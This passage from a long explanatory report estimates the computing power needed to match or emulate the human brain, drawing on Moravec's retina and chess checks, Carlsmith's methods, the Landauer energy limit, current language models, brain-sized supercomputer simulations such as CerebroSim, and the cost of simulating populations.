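The salamander figure depends heavily on how many cells share the network's early layers, which account for most of the computation. With the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the computation per cell would be about 200 times higher. The networks' task is also harder than that of Moravec's programs, because it involves predicting the cells' spikes and not just finding edges. Even so, Carlsmith suspects that the networks use more computation than necessary. A network that recognises objects in larger, colour images ten times a second needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. This is half of what the salamander network needs for a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels, and recognising objects presumably includes finding their edges.

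### Scaling up from the retina

The choice of what to scale by makes as much difference as the retina figure itself. The table uses Carlsmith's ratios.

| Scaled by | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's retina figure (instructions/s) | Whole brain, from the two networks (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |
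| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

Estimates of even the retina's volume differ. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. Sarpeshkar's figures, an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, give 0.4 cubic centimetres and a ratio of about 4,000. Using that ratio would reduce Moravec's estimate for the brain to 4 × 10^12 instructions per second.

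Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the 1980s he had scaled from the retina to the brain by number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold. He argued that evolution could have made the brain's neurons smaller and more numerous for the same energy and materials, so size is a fairer measure of what they do. Sandberg objected that the two tissues differ in structure and constraints, and preferred to count neurons. Volume also includes the long fibres that carry signals across the brain, and the retina has little of this wiring.

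The remaining differences between the retina and the rest of the brain could make the estimate too high or too low. The retina probably learns less, and it has fewer connections and less feedback, so a cubic millimetre of cortex might do more computing than one of retina. Moravec thought the retina might do more, because animals depend so much on sight that selection for better retinas has been strong.

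### The chess check

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special-purpose chips that processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could put about a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to effective use in chess. If so, the close match between the two players supported the estimate.

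Nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain performed the equivalent of 10^13 instructions per second, the same match would imply an efficiency of about a third, and at 10^17 it would imply one in 30,000. Without an independent reason to prefer one of these efficiencies, the chess result does little to distinguish between estimates of the brain's computing power. The result also depends on how good the program was. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributes the rise of computer chess partly to good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions, as well as to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. A better program could have beaten Kasparov on a slower machine, and Moravec's check would then have supported a lower estimate for the brain.

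He also drew support from memory capacity. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate, and computers had kept to about that ratio since the earliest machines. He attributed the ratio to what customers want from machines that work at a human pace. AI hardware has not kept to it. NVIDIA's V100 has about 30,000 megabytes of memory for 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly 1/3,000 of what the old ratio would give if an instruction counts as one FLOP.

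### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Carlsmith calls Moravec's approach the functional method. The forecaster finds a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scales up from the program's computing needs:

FLOP/s for the brain = program's FLOP/s × extra needed to reach human level ÷ share of the brain that does the job

He applied it to the visual cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network includes the right label among its five guesses about 95 percent of the time, roughly as often as a person who took the same test. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the starting figure is 10^10 FLOP/s.

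The comparison has some basis in biology. Early layers of such networks contain units that respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as do many neurons in V1, the cortical area that handles early visual processing. Cadena and colleagues used a network trained to classify images to account for about half of the predictable variation in the firing of V1 neurons in monkeys. Other researchers have used networks to design images that make neurons in V4, a later visual area, fire above their natural rates.

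The other two numbers in the formula are largely guesses. Carlsmith took V1 to hold 0.3 to 3 percent of the brain's neurons, and the visual cortex as a whole 1 to 10 percent. He then tried three sets of assumptions:

| | Part of the visual system's capacity doing this job | Share of the brain | Extra computing for human level | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
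| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The tenfold factor allows for the eye's higher resolution. The hundredfold factor is the increase in computation needed in 2020 to run a network that performed better on photographs unlike those it was trained on. Of the factor of 1,000, Carlsmith says he "pulled this number out of thin air".

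The share of the brain is the weaker of the two guesses. It is hard to estimate and may not even exist, because the visual cortex has no separate part for naming objects. Carlsmith compares the question to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" In mice, V1 activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. When Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, the image accounted for more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of them.

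The estimate also depends on which program is used. A program that locates every object in a picture, instead of labelling the whole picture, needed about 300 times as much computing per image as EfficientNet-B2. Programs for other senses and skills have given lower estimates. Eric Drexler estimated that a speech recogniser used about 10^9 FLOP/s and matched it to more than 0.1 percent of the brain, which gave about 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He got 10^13 from a translation system, and Kurzweil got 10^14 from a program that locates sounds.

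Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than the mechanistic count, but treats them as weak evidence that the top of his mechanistic range is not much too low. The visual estimate would be well above 10^17 only if EfficientNet-B2 did about a thousandth of the computing needed for just 1 percent of V1.

### The energy limit

Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whichever it held. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible, has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total fall, so the machine must release at least as much entropy into its surroundings, in the form of heat. The smallest possible amount of heat is

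energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At the brain's temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Converting this into FLOP/s also requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. An 8-bit multiplication on an ordinary computer turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. At that rate, 20 watts could power about 9 × 10^20 operations per second. Existing designs for digital multipliers erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers the figure to about 10^19.

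None of these figures is a strict ceiling on the computing needed to match the brain, because the principle limits only the erasure of bits. A machine can avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. For example, factoring a large number into two primes may take a computer an enormous amount of arithmetic, but it need not erase anything, because multiplying the factors gives the number back. A brain that worked reversibly could in principle do useful work equivalent to more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts.

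Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith thought that the brain does not compute reversibly. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that to decide which way to dodge a flying rock, the brain has to reduce the light from trillions of photons to a single answer and discard the rest of the information. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought that some nearly reversible processes might contribute to the brain's computing, but saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to do.

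The limit is also loose in the other direction, because real machinery uses far more energy than the minimum. The V100 uses about a billion times the energy of one bit erasure for each FLOP. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times k × T. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, so on his view 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough. This argument does not need Landauer's principle and is more persuasive than the one from erased bits, but it relies on a judgement about how efficient cells are.

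Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain's task performance is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit does not apply to emulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulations that track molecules start at 10^25 FLOP/s. These estimates may be right even though the brain runs on 20 watts, because simulating a physical process in detail can take far more arithmetic than the process itself performs.

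### Communication inside the brain

A computer that moves data too slowly leaves its arithmetic units idle, so the amount of communication inside the brain may indicate how much computing it does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) measures this communication in traversed edges per second. The unit comes from a supercomputer test in which a machine starts at one point in a huge random network and spreads outwards along every connection, or edge. The score is the number of edges it follows per second.

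In the brain, the researchers treat each neuron as a point, each synapse as an edge and each arriving spike as one traversal:

TEPS = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse = 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14

The estimate uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, so its range implies between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second. The mechanistic count also begins by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate, so an error in either number affects both estimates equally. Unlike the mechanistic count, this estimate doesn't require deciding how many FLOP a spike is worth. However, it leaves out communication within neurons and assumes that a spike carries no more information than one step in the test.

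In 2014 the best computer on the test, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10^13, near the bottom of the brain's range. NVIDIA led Graph 500's November 2025 ranking for the test with a commercial cluster of 8,192 H100 chips, which scored 4.1 × 10^14, within the brain's range. The network in its test had 2.2 trillion points, far more than the brain has neurons, but only 35 trillion edges, at most a fifth of AI Impacts' synapse count.

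AI Impacts then converted communication into computation. Across eight leading supercomputers, the researchers found 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each traversed edge per second (TEPS). If brains have the same ratio, they perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate depends heavily on the numerical precision at which computer speed is measured. At 64-bit precision, the NVIDIA cluster's peak speed works out to between 700 and 1,300 FLOP/s per TEPS, not far from the old ratio. At 16 bits, the ratio is about 20,000, which would put the brain at up to 10^19 FLOP/s. The higher figure comes entirely from the design of AI chips.

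Christiano compared communication in the brain with that of a single chip, the V100. Assuming about ten bits per spike, he estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 moves 10 times as much to and from its memory and 300 times as much to other chips. If a designer who is good at one thing tends to be good at others, the brain should perform no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. Comparing memory instead gives a much higher estimate, because at one byte per synapse, matching the brain's storage would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together supply 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check Christiano's figures and discussed communication mainly to encourage further work.

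### Carlsmith's overall conclusion

After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgements, and they allow a substantial chance that the answer lies between the two figures. He consulted more than 30 experts but did not try to make them a representative sample, and he warned that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

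### Running a current AI model

Today's language models offer a check that was not available in 2020. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use, a parameter being one of the numbers that training adjusts. The arithmetic is therefore about

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

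Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in late 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token. At two operations per parameter and an assumed 100 tokens per second, it needs 2 × 37 billion × 100, or 7.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Processing earlier text adds to this, so 10^13 is a fair round figure. This is at the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and a hundredth of the 10^15 he thought was probably enough.

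OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their strongest models. If one of them used a trillion parameters per token at the same speed, it would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, still below 10^15.

Models of this class can write working code from a description in well under an hour, one of Carlsmith's examples of a task to match. DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised relative of DeepSeek-V3.2, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. It wrote and checked many possible proofs, so the figure for a single stream of text understates the computing behind its best results. A thousand streams at once would take 10^16 FLOP/s.

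For tasks like these, a working system is better evidence than any estimate from the brain. It shows that programming as well as a typical professional does not require 10^18 FLOP/s. It does not give a figure for everything people do, because a text model does not control a body or follow a moving scene, and its parameters normally stay fixed while it works. Scaling the figure up to the whole brain would require an arbitrary guess about what share of the brain's abilities the model covers. A guess of 1 percent, for example, would give 10^15 FLOP/s. The model's figure also covers only running it, and training it took vastly more computing.

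None of this applies to emulation. DeepSeek-V3.2 has fewer than 1 percent as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and no part of it corresponds to any particular neuron. Its training only had to find some computation that produces good answers, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own computation, even where that is very inefficient. For example, a computer can multiply two 32-bit numbers in a single FLOP, while a person might take five minutes to do it mentally. An emulation of that person running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 3 × 10^17 FLOP, and its answer might well be wrong.

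## Checking the estimates against brain-sized simulations

Research groups have used several supercomputers to run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. These runs provide a check on the estimates by showing how much hardware a brain-sized model takes in practice. Journalists sometimes call them simulations of the human brain, but the networks resemble a brain mainly in size.

### How to read a claim

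The number of synapses is a better guide to a simulation's size than the number of neurons, which headlines usually give, because synapses take up most of the memory. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists, in a survey of earlier work, a model with 68 billion neurons, which sounds close to a whole brain. That model covered only the cerebellum, where the paper puts the average at 85 synapses per neuron. At that average, the model would have about 6 trillion synapses, 6 percent of the lowest estimate for the brain.

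The neuron model and the wiring matter just as much. A neuron with 10,000 compartments takes three million times as much arithmetic as the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron. A program can connect neurons purely at random, use connection probabilities taken from brain scans, or copy connections that researchers have traced in tissue. Only traced connections reproduce the circuits of a particular brain. Whether the synapses change during the run also matters, because a network with fixed synapses takes less memory but cannot learn.

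A claim about a simulation's speed should give both the biological time and the slowdown. Biological time is the length of brain activity simulated, often a few seconds, and the slowdown is the computing time divided by the biological time. The slowdown depends on how often the neurons fire. For a 2009 IBM simulation based on the anatomy of cats, Lu and colleagues list a slowdown of 643 for each spike per second of average firing rate. The neurons averaged 19.1 spikes per second, so the actual slowdown was about 12,000.

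With the slowdown and the sustained speed, a reader can work out the figure to compare with estimates such as Carlsmith's:

FLOP per second of brain activity = sustained FLOP/s × slowdown

| Project | Neuron model | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | Single point | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Random | 2,400 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | Single point | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Random, with probabilities from brain scans | 65 to 119 |
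| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | Many compartments | 9 million | 26 billion | Built from mouse databases | 32 |
| JUPITER, 2025 | Single point | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Random | Projection only |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | Single point | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Random, with probabilities from brain scans | Not stated |

### The K computer

RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes a simulation on what was then Japan's leading supercomputer. It used 82,944 processors and took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in about 1 percent of the brain's network. The researchers wanted to find the limits of the machine and of NEST, their simulation software. They connected the neurons at random and did not expect to learn anything about the brain.

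The program used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons, partly to allow for synapses changing with activity. At that rate, 10.4 trillion synapses would fill 250 terabytes, but the run used about a petabyte, four times as much. Multiplying the number of synapses by the bytes per synapse can therefore underestimate the memory needed, because the program also needs space to keep track of which neurons connect to which processors.

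Markus Diesmann, who led the team, reasoned that if K could hold 1 percent of the brain's network, an exascale computer (10^18 FLOP/s) could hold all of it, and he hoped for such machines within a decade. His forecast concerned the network's size, not the simulation's speed. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* gives K's peak speed as 11.3 petaFLOP/s. A machine a hundred times larger would be exascale, but at the same efficiency it would still take 40 minutes to simulate each second of activity. Simulating the whole network in real time would need a peak speed of 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

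### Lu and colleagues' Digital Brain

Eleven years later, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, they describe scanning the paper's corresponding author with MRI and dividing his brain into small cubes (voxels). The amount of grey matter in a voxel set its number of neurons, and a scan of the brain's long fibres set the chance of a connection between any two voxels. Because a cortical voxel holds about 830,000 neurons, the scans constrain the wiring only coarsely. The program drew the individual connections at random.

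The synapse count is less impressive than the neuron count. Cortical neurons in the model receive 1,000 inputs on average, about a tenth as many as real ones. Lu and colleagues also report 47.8 trillion synapses in total, but the average inputs they list for each region add up to only about 24 trillion, half that number. They may have counted two kinds of receptor at each connection as two synapses. The lower number also fits the computer's memory better. The processors had 224 terabytes between them, or 4.7 bytes for each of 47.8 trillion synapses, which is too little to store the source, type and weight that the program keeps for each one without compression.

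Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons averaged 7 spikes per second, and 118.8 seconds when they averaged 30. A straight line through these two points gives about 50 seconds at a firing rate of zero, so most of the time at 7 spikes per second seems to go on work that the program repeats at every one-millisecond step. Lowering the firing rate from 7 spikes per second to Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 would save less than a quarter of the time.

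Arithmetic needed only a small fraction of the 65 seconds. Updating the neurons takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per simulated second, allowing 4 FLOP per step for the voltage and about 20 more for the four types of synapse. Delivering the spikes, at one addition each, adds about 3 × 10^14. At its peak speed of 126 petaFLOP/s, the machine could have performed 8.2 × 10^18 FLOP in 65 seconds, over 3,000 times what the simulation needed. A single H100 chip has enough 32-bit speed to do this arithmetic in the same time, but far too little memory.

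The speeds that Lu and colleagues measured give an upper limit that does not depend on this count. Each graphics processor had a peak of about 9 teraFLOP/s. The fastest part of the program ran at 0.15 teraFLOP/s per processor, and the part that added up arriving spikes ran at 0.002 to 0.003 teraFLOP/s, about 0.03 percent of peak. Even if the whole program had run at the fastest speed, one second of simulated activity would have taken 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. The arithmetic for this model therefore falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s or just above it. Running the model in real time at the same efficiency, however, would take a machine with a peak of 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

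Wang and Aimone (2024) note in their commentary on the run, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, that it covered roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses with roughly a tenth of an exascale machine's FLOP/s. They infer that today's largest computers are about big enough to model every synapse. That is reasonable for size, but it doesn't account for the simulation running 65 times slower than real time.

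### A detailed mouse cortex

A 2025 run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated far fewer neurons, each in far more detail. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and its Japanese partners modelled each neuron in a mouse's cortex as a branching tree of compartments, each with its own voltage and ion flows. They based the cells and the wiring between 86 regions on the institute's databases of mouse neurons and connections. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post.

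*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for this run, about 2 percent of what Fugaku sustains on Linpack. If both figures describe the same run, each simulated second of activity took 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. Scaling to 86 billion neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The 10,000-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model and the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues gave almost the same total, so the high estimates for detailed neurons are realistic as engineering figures. The scaling probably overstates the need, because most human neurons are small cerebellar cells with few branches. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex gives 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

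### The JUPITER projection

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, concluded that JUPITER, a German exascale computer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about a fortieth of the synapses projected for JUPITER. It used 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian machine. To find how much memory and set-up time each processor would need for larger networks, they had four processors build their share of a network as if the rest of it existed. No spikes travelled through these partial networks, so the test could not show how fast a full one would run.

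Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had shown such a network could be "scaled up and run on JUPITER", which a reader could easily take to mean that it had already run there.

The projection is plausible in terms of memory. JUPITER has 23,536 graphics processors with 96 gigabytes each, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026). That gives 23 bytes per synapse for 100 trillion synapses, close to the 25 available in the largest run on Leonardo. But 100 trillion synapses may be less than a third of the connections in a human cortex, since Golosio and colleagues describe 35 trillion as about 10 percent.

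### CerebroSim

CerebroSim is the largest of these simulations by number of synapses. Guangnan Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in China ran it on 18,432 nodes (units with their own processors and memory) of LineShine, the top-ranked supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Its weights are fixed and its wiring probabilities come from brain scans, as in the Digital Brain.

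The program sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s. Each node has a peak of 120.6 teraFLOP/s, so the nodes together have a peak of

18,432 × 120.6 teraFLOP/s = 2,223 petaFLOP/s

and the program used 1.1 percent of it. CerebroSim ran at almost the same speed as LineShine reaches on HPCG, the benchmark that mostly moves data, so HPCG results are a much better guide than Linpack to how a machine will perform on a brain model.

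One cause of the low speed is the small size of the messages. Neurons fire rarely, so a processor has little data to send at each step, but it has to send it to many others. The run had 294,912 processes, and each sent spikes to an average of about 19,000 others, in messages averaging 357 bytes. A network link works near full speed only with packets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, and Feng and colleagues calculate that messages this small would use about 4.4 percent of its capacity.

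The other main cause is scattered memory access. When a spike arrives, the program looks up the neuron's synapses and updates a voltage at the far end of each one. Those voltages are spread across memory, and each update involves very little arithmetic. A node can read about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory. If each synapse takes 8 bytes and needs one addition, the node can process at most roughly 10^12 synapses a second, which amounts to 10^12 FLOP/s. That is less than 1 percent of the node's peak, even if the program reads everything in order.

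Feng and colleagues reduced the message problem by routing messages through intermediate processors, which combine those heading the same way. The program also sends messages early, which is possible because a real spike takes time to travel along an axon. In the model this delay averages 76 time steps, so most messages can travel while the processors do other work. Depending on the test, combining messages and sending them early made the whole program 59 to 262 percent faster than standard communication routines did.

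CerebroSim can save memory by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. The program draws each neuron's connections, weights and delays from a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. It can therefore discard the synapses and rebuild them from the seed whenever the neuron fires. In a test that simulated under 1 percent of the brain on 144 nodes, a more compact index cut memory use to 65 percent of the original, and regeneration cut it to 21.8 percent.

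This method works only because the wiring is random and never changes. A program cannot regenerate connections measured in a real brain or weights changed by learning, so it would have to store them. LineShine's nodes have about 13 petabytes of memory in total. At the eight bytes per synapse that Sandberg and Bostrom allow, 10^15 synapses would take 8 petabytes and would fit. At the 24 bytes per synapse of the K computer run, they would take 24 petabytes and would not fit.

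Feng and colleagues report that the computing in the main phase took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, depending on the size of the test, but they do not state how many seconds of brain activity they simulated. If they simulated 10 seconds, the simulation ran about 290 times slower than the brain, and each second of activity took 7 × 10^18 FLOP, far above Carlsmith's range. If they simulated 10 minutes, it ran about 5 times slower, and each second took 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP. We therefore cannot tell from the published speed of 24.44 petaFLOP/s how much computing a brain of simple neurons needs.

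### The memory wall

Processor speed has grown faster than the speed of data transfer, and computer engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. Amir Gholami and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the peak speed of server hardware had grown about 3-fold every two years over the previous two decades. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, had grown 1.6-fold every two years, and the bandwidth of the links between chips had grown 1.4-fold.

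Over 20 years, these rates compound to increases of about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links. A program limited by memory would therefore have sped up about 500 times less than peak arithmetic speed increased.

A forecast can change by many years depending on which part of the hardware limits the simulation. Running the Digital Brain in real time, with the same number of chips and the same software, would require hardware 65 times faster. The wait for that hardware would be about 8 years if arithmetic were the limit, 18 if memory bandwidth were, and 25 if the links were. Extending the trend in peak FLOP/s gives the earliest of these dates, which the runs suggest is the wrong one to use.

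Using more chips helps up to a point. When Feng and colleagues moved the whole-brain model from 4,608 nodes to 18,432, it ran about 3.8 times as fast, close to the ideal of four. But the efficiency of a half-brain model fell to 71 percent on the largest machine, because the nodes no longer had enough computing to do while messages travelled. Software can also improve. The Digital Brain used about a fifteenth as much peak capacity per synapse as the K computer run, but much of that gain may come from longer time steps, since NEST runs on K used steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

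Neuromorphic computers have hardware modelled on the brain, with many small processors that exchange spikes as neurons do. Steve Furber, who led the design of one such machine, SpiNNaker, told Scientific American that ordinary supercomputers have connections much less suited to modelling brains in real time. He believed SpiNNaker could run larger spiking networks in real time than any other machine. The networks were still small, however, and an earlier version with 500,000 processors modelled 80,000 neurons.

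IBM simulated a huge array of cores from its neuromorphic chip, TrueNorth, on a conventional supercomputer. The simulation had 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses and ran 388 times slower than real time. It is not a result from neuromorphic hardware, though it is easy to mistake for one. Wang and Aimone think such hardware may become more attractive as models include more varied neurons, because graphics processors work best when every unit does the same thing.

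### What the networks leave out

None of the human-sized simulations used wiring traced in a human brain. An MRI scan can suggest that two regions are strongly connected, but it does not show which of the hundreds of thousands of neurons in one voxel connect to which neurons in another. Tangermann reports that Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told New Scientist that even with simulations as large as a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

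The runs also leave out most learning. Feng and colleagues write that CerebroSim's synapses are fixed because the evidence is too weak to set rules for how synapses change across a whole brain. Even with good rules, the runs are too short and too slow to show much learning. Lu and colleagues took their timings from a run of four simulated seconds. Learning and the rewiring of synapses can take months, and a simulation running 65 times slower than real time would need more than five years to cover one month. Wang and Aimone therefore want simulations that run much faster than real time. They also expect that learning and dendrites could eventually make the neurons need more computing power than the synapses, whereas today the synapses need more.

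The simulations provide little evidence about behaviour. Lu and colleagues adjusted their model until it matched functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. For a person at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, but a close match is unsurprising because the researchers had fitted the model to these scans. They did the fitting on a network of 200 million neurons, with about 100 synapses each, and found that larger networks with the same settings gave very similar signals. Since the smaller network matches the scans as well as one with 86 billion neurons, the match cannot show that the brain's abilities require the larger size.

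In the second test, a person looked at stimuli and rated them from 0 to 10. The researchers worked out an input from the person's own scans and fed it into the model's primary visual cortex. The simulated activity there matched the real scans almost perfectly, at about 0.98, but the match across the whole brain was only 0.52. A formula fitted to the real scans then predicted the ratings from the simulated scans with a correlation of 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation. This shows that some information about the task spread through the network realistically, but the model did not process the stimuli or produce the ratings itself.

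For CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues compared how 5,638 neurons from one part of the cortex fired under normal and epileptic settings, and found that the epileptic network fired more irregularly. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and real functional MRI signals.

The runs test how much hardware a chosen model needs, but they cannot show whether the model was the right choice. If integrate-and-fire neurons are enough, the runs show that machines of the necessary size exist but are still too slow. If dendrites matter, the Fugaku run implies that a human-sized model would need about 10,000 times as much arithmetic per second of activity as Carlsmith's upper figure.

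### Missing data

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (Igarashi, 2025) estimates that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could arrive around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044, and a human brain probably later. These dates are for models built from measurements of real brains, so Igarashi followed trends in classifying cell types, mapping connections and recording activity on a large scale, as well as trends in supercomputers. He attributes the lack of a human simulation to limits in both computing and measurement. A network of 86 billion neurons ran in 2024, but a random network with the right number of neurons needs almost none of these measurements. Faster computers alone would not bring the models Igarashi describes much closer.

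Zanichelli and colleagues go further and call the shortage of data "a more fundamental limitation" than hardware. A map of the connections shows which neurons touch, but it usually lacks the molecular details that determine how strongly one affects another. Recordings of activity can fill some of the gap, but many different settings of a model may reproduce the same recording. To choose between them, researchers need to switch particular neurons on or off and observe what changes. They also need the map and the recordings to come from the same animal, which is very rare.

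Recording brain activity lags behind mapping brain structure. Researchers have fully mapped the brains of adult fruit flies, but no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million cortical neurons but measure calcium signals, which are slower than spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap to persist in larger brains, so modellers will have to infer what many neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

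Mapping a human brain would also be extremely expensive at current prices. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and the true cost could be higher because human neurons are often larger and harder to trace than a young fish's. Imaging even a small mammal's brain can produce an exabyte (a million terabytes) of images.

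In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains were three to eight years away, and that a human emulation was a few decades away. It expects the human emulation to need an entire data centre, and says that even with more computing, researchers might still have to guess what some neurons do.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. That is about 140 hours per person, far more than a typical study collects. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons. The data may help a model predict brain signals, but they will not include the connections and spikes of individual neurons, which an emulation needs.

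## Estimating the computing needed to simulate many people

Simulating a population takes the computing for one update of one person, multiplied by the number of people and the number of updates. The program also has to work out what people do to each other:

total = (people × steps × cost per step) + (contacts × cost per contact)

A step is one round of updates, covering, for example, 15 minutes of a simulated day. Contacts add little computing when each person interacts with only a few others. Eight billion people with ten contacts each form 40 billion pairs, but a program that checked every possible pair would have to check 3 × 10^19 at each step.

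The computing needed per step depends on how much detail the program gives each person. The table gives estimates of the computing needed to simulate one day in the lives of a million people.

| Each person is | Cost per person | Cost for a million people | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of rules | 30 events × 27,000 operations = 8 × 10^5 operations | 8 × 10^11 operations | 6 minutes on one 2.4 GHz processor core |
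| A language model playing a role | 100 actions × 1,000 tokens × 2 × 10^10 FLOP = 2 × 10^15 FLOP | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | 23 days on one H100 at peak speed |
| A simulated brain | 86,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,800 years on one H100 at peak speed |

Simulating people with a language model instead of rules takes more than a billion times as much computing, and simulating their brains takes 40,000 times as much as using the language model.

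### Rule-based agents

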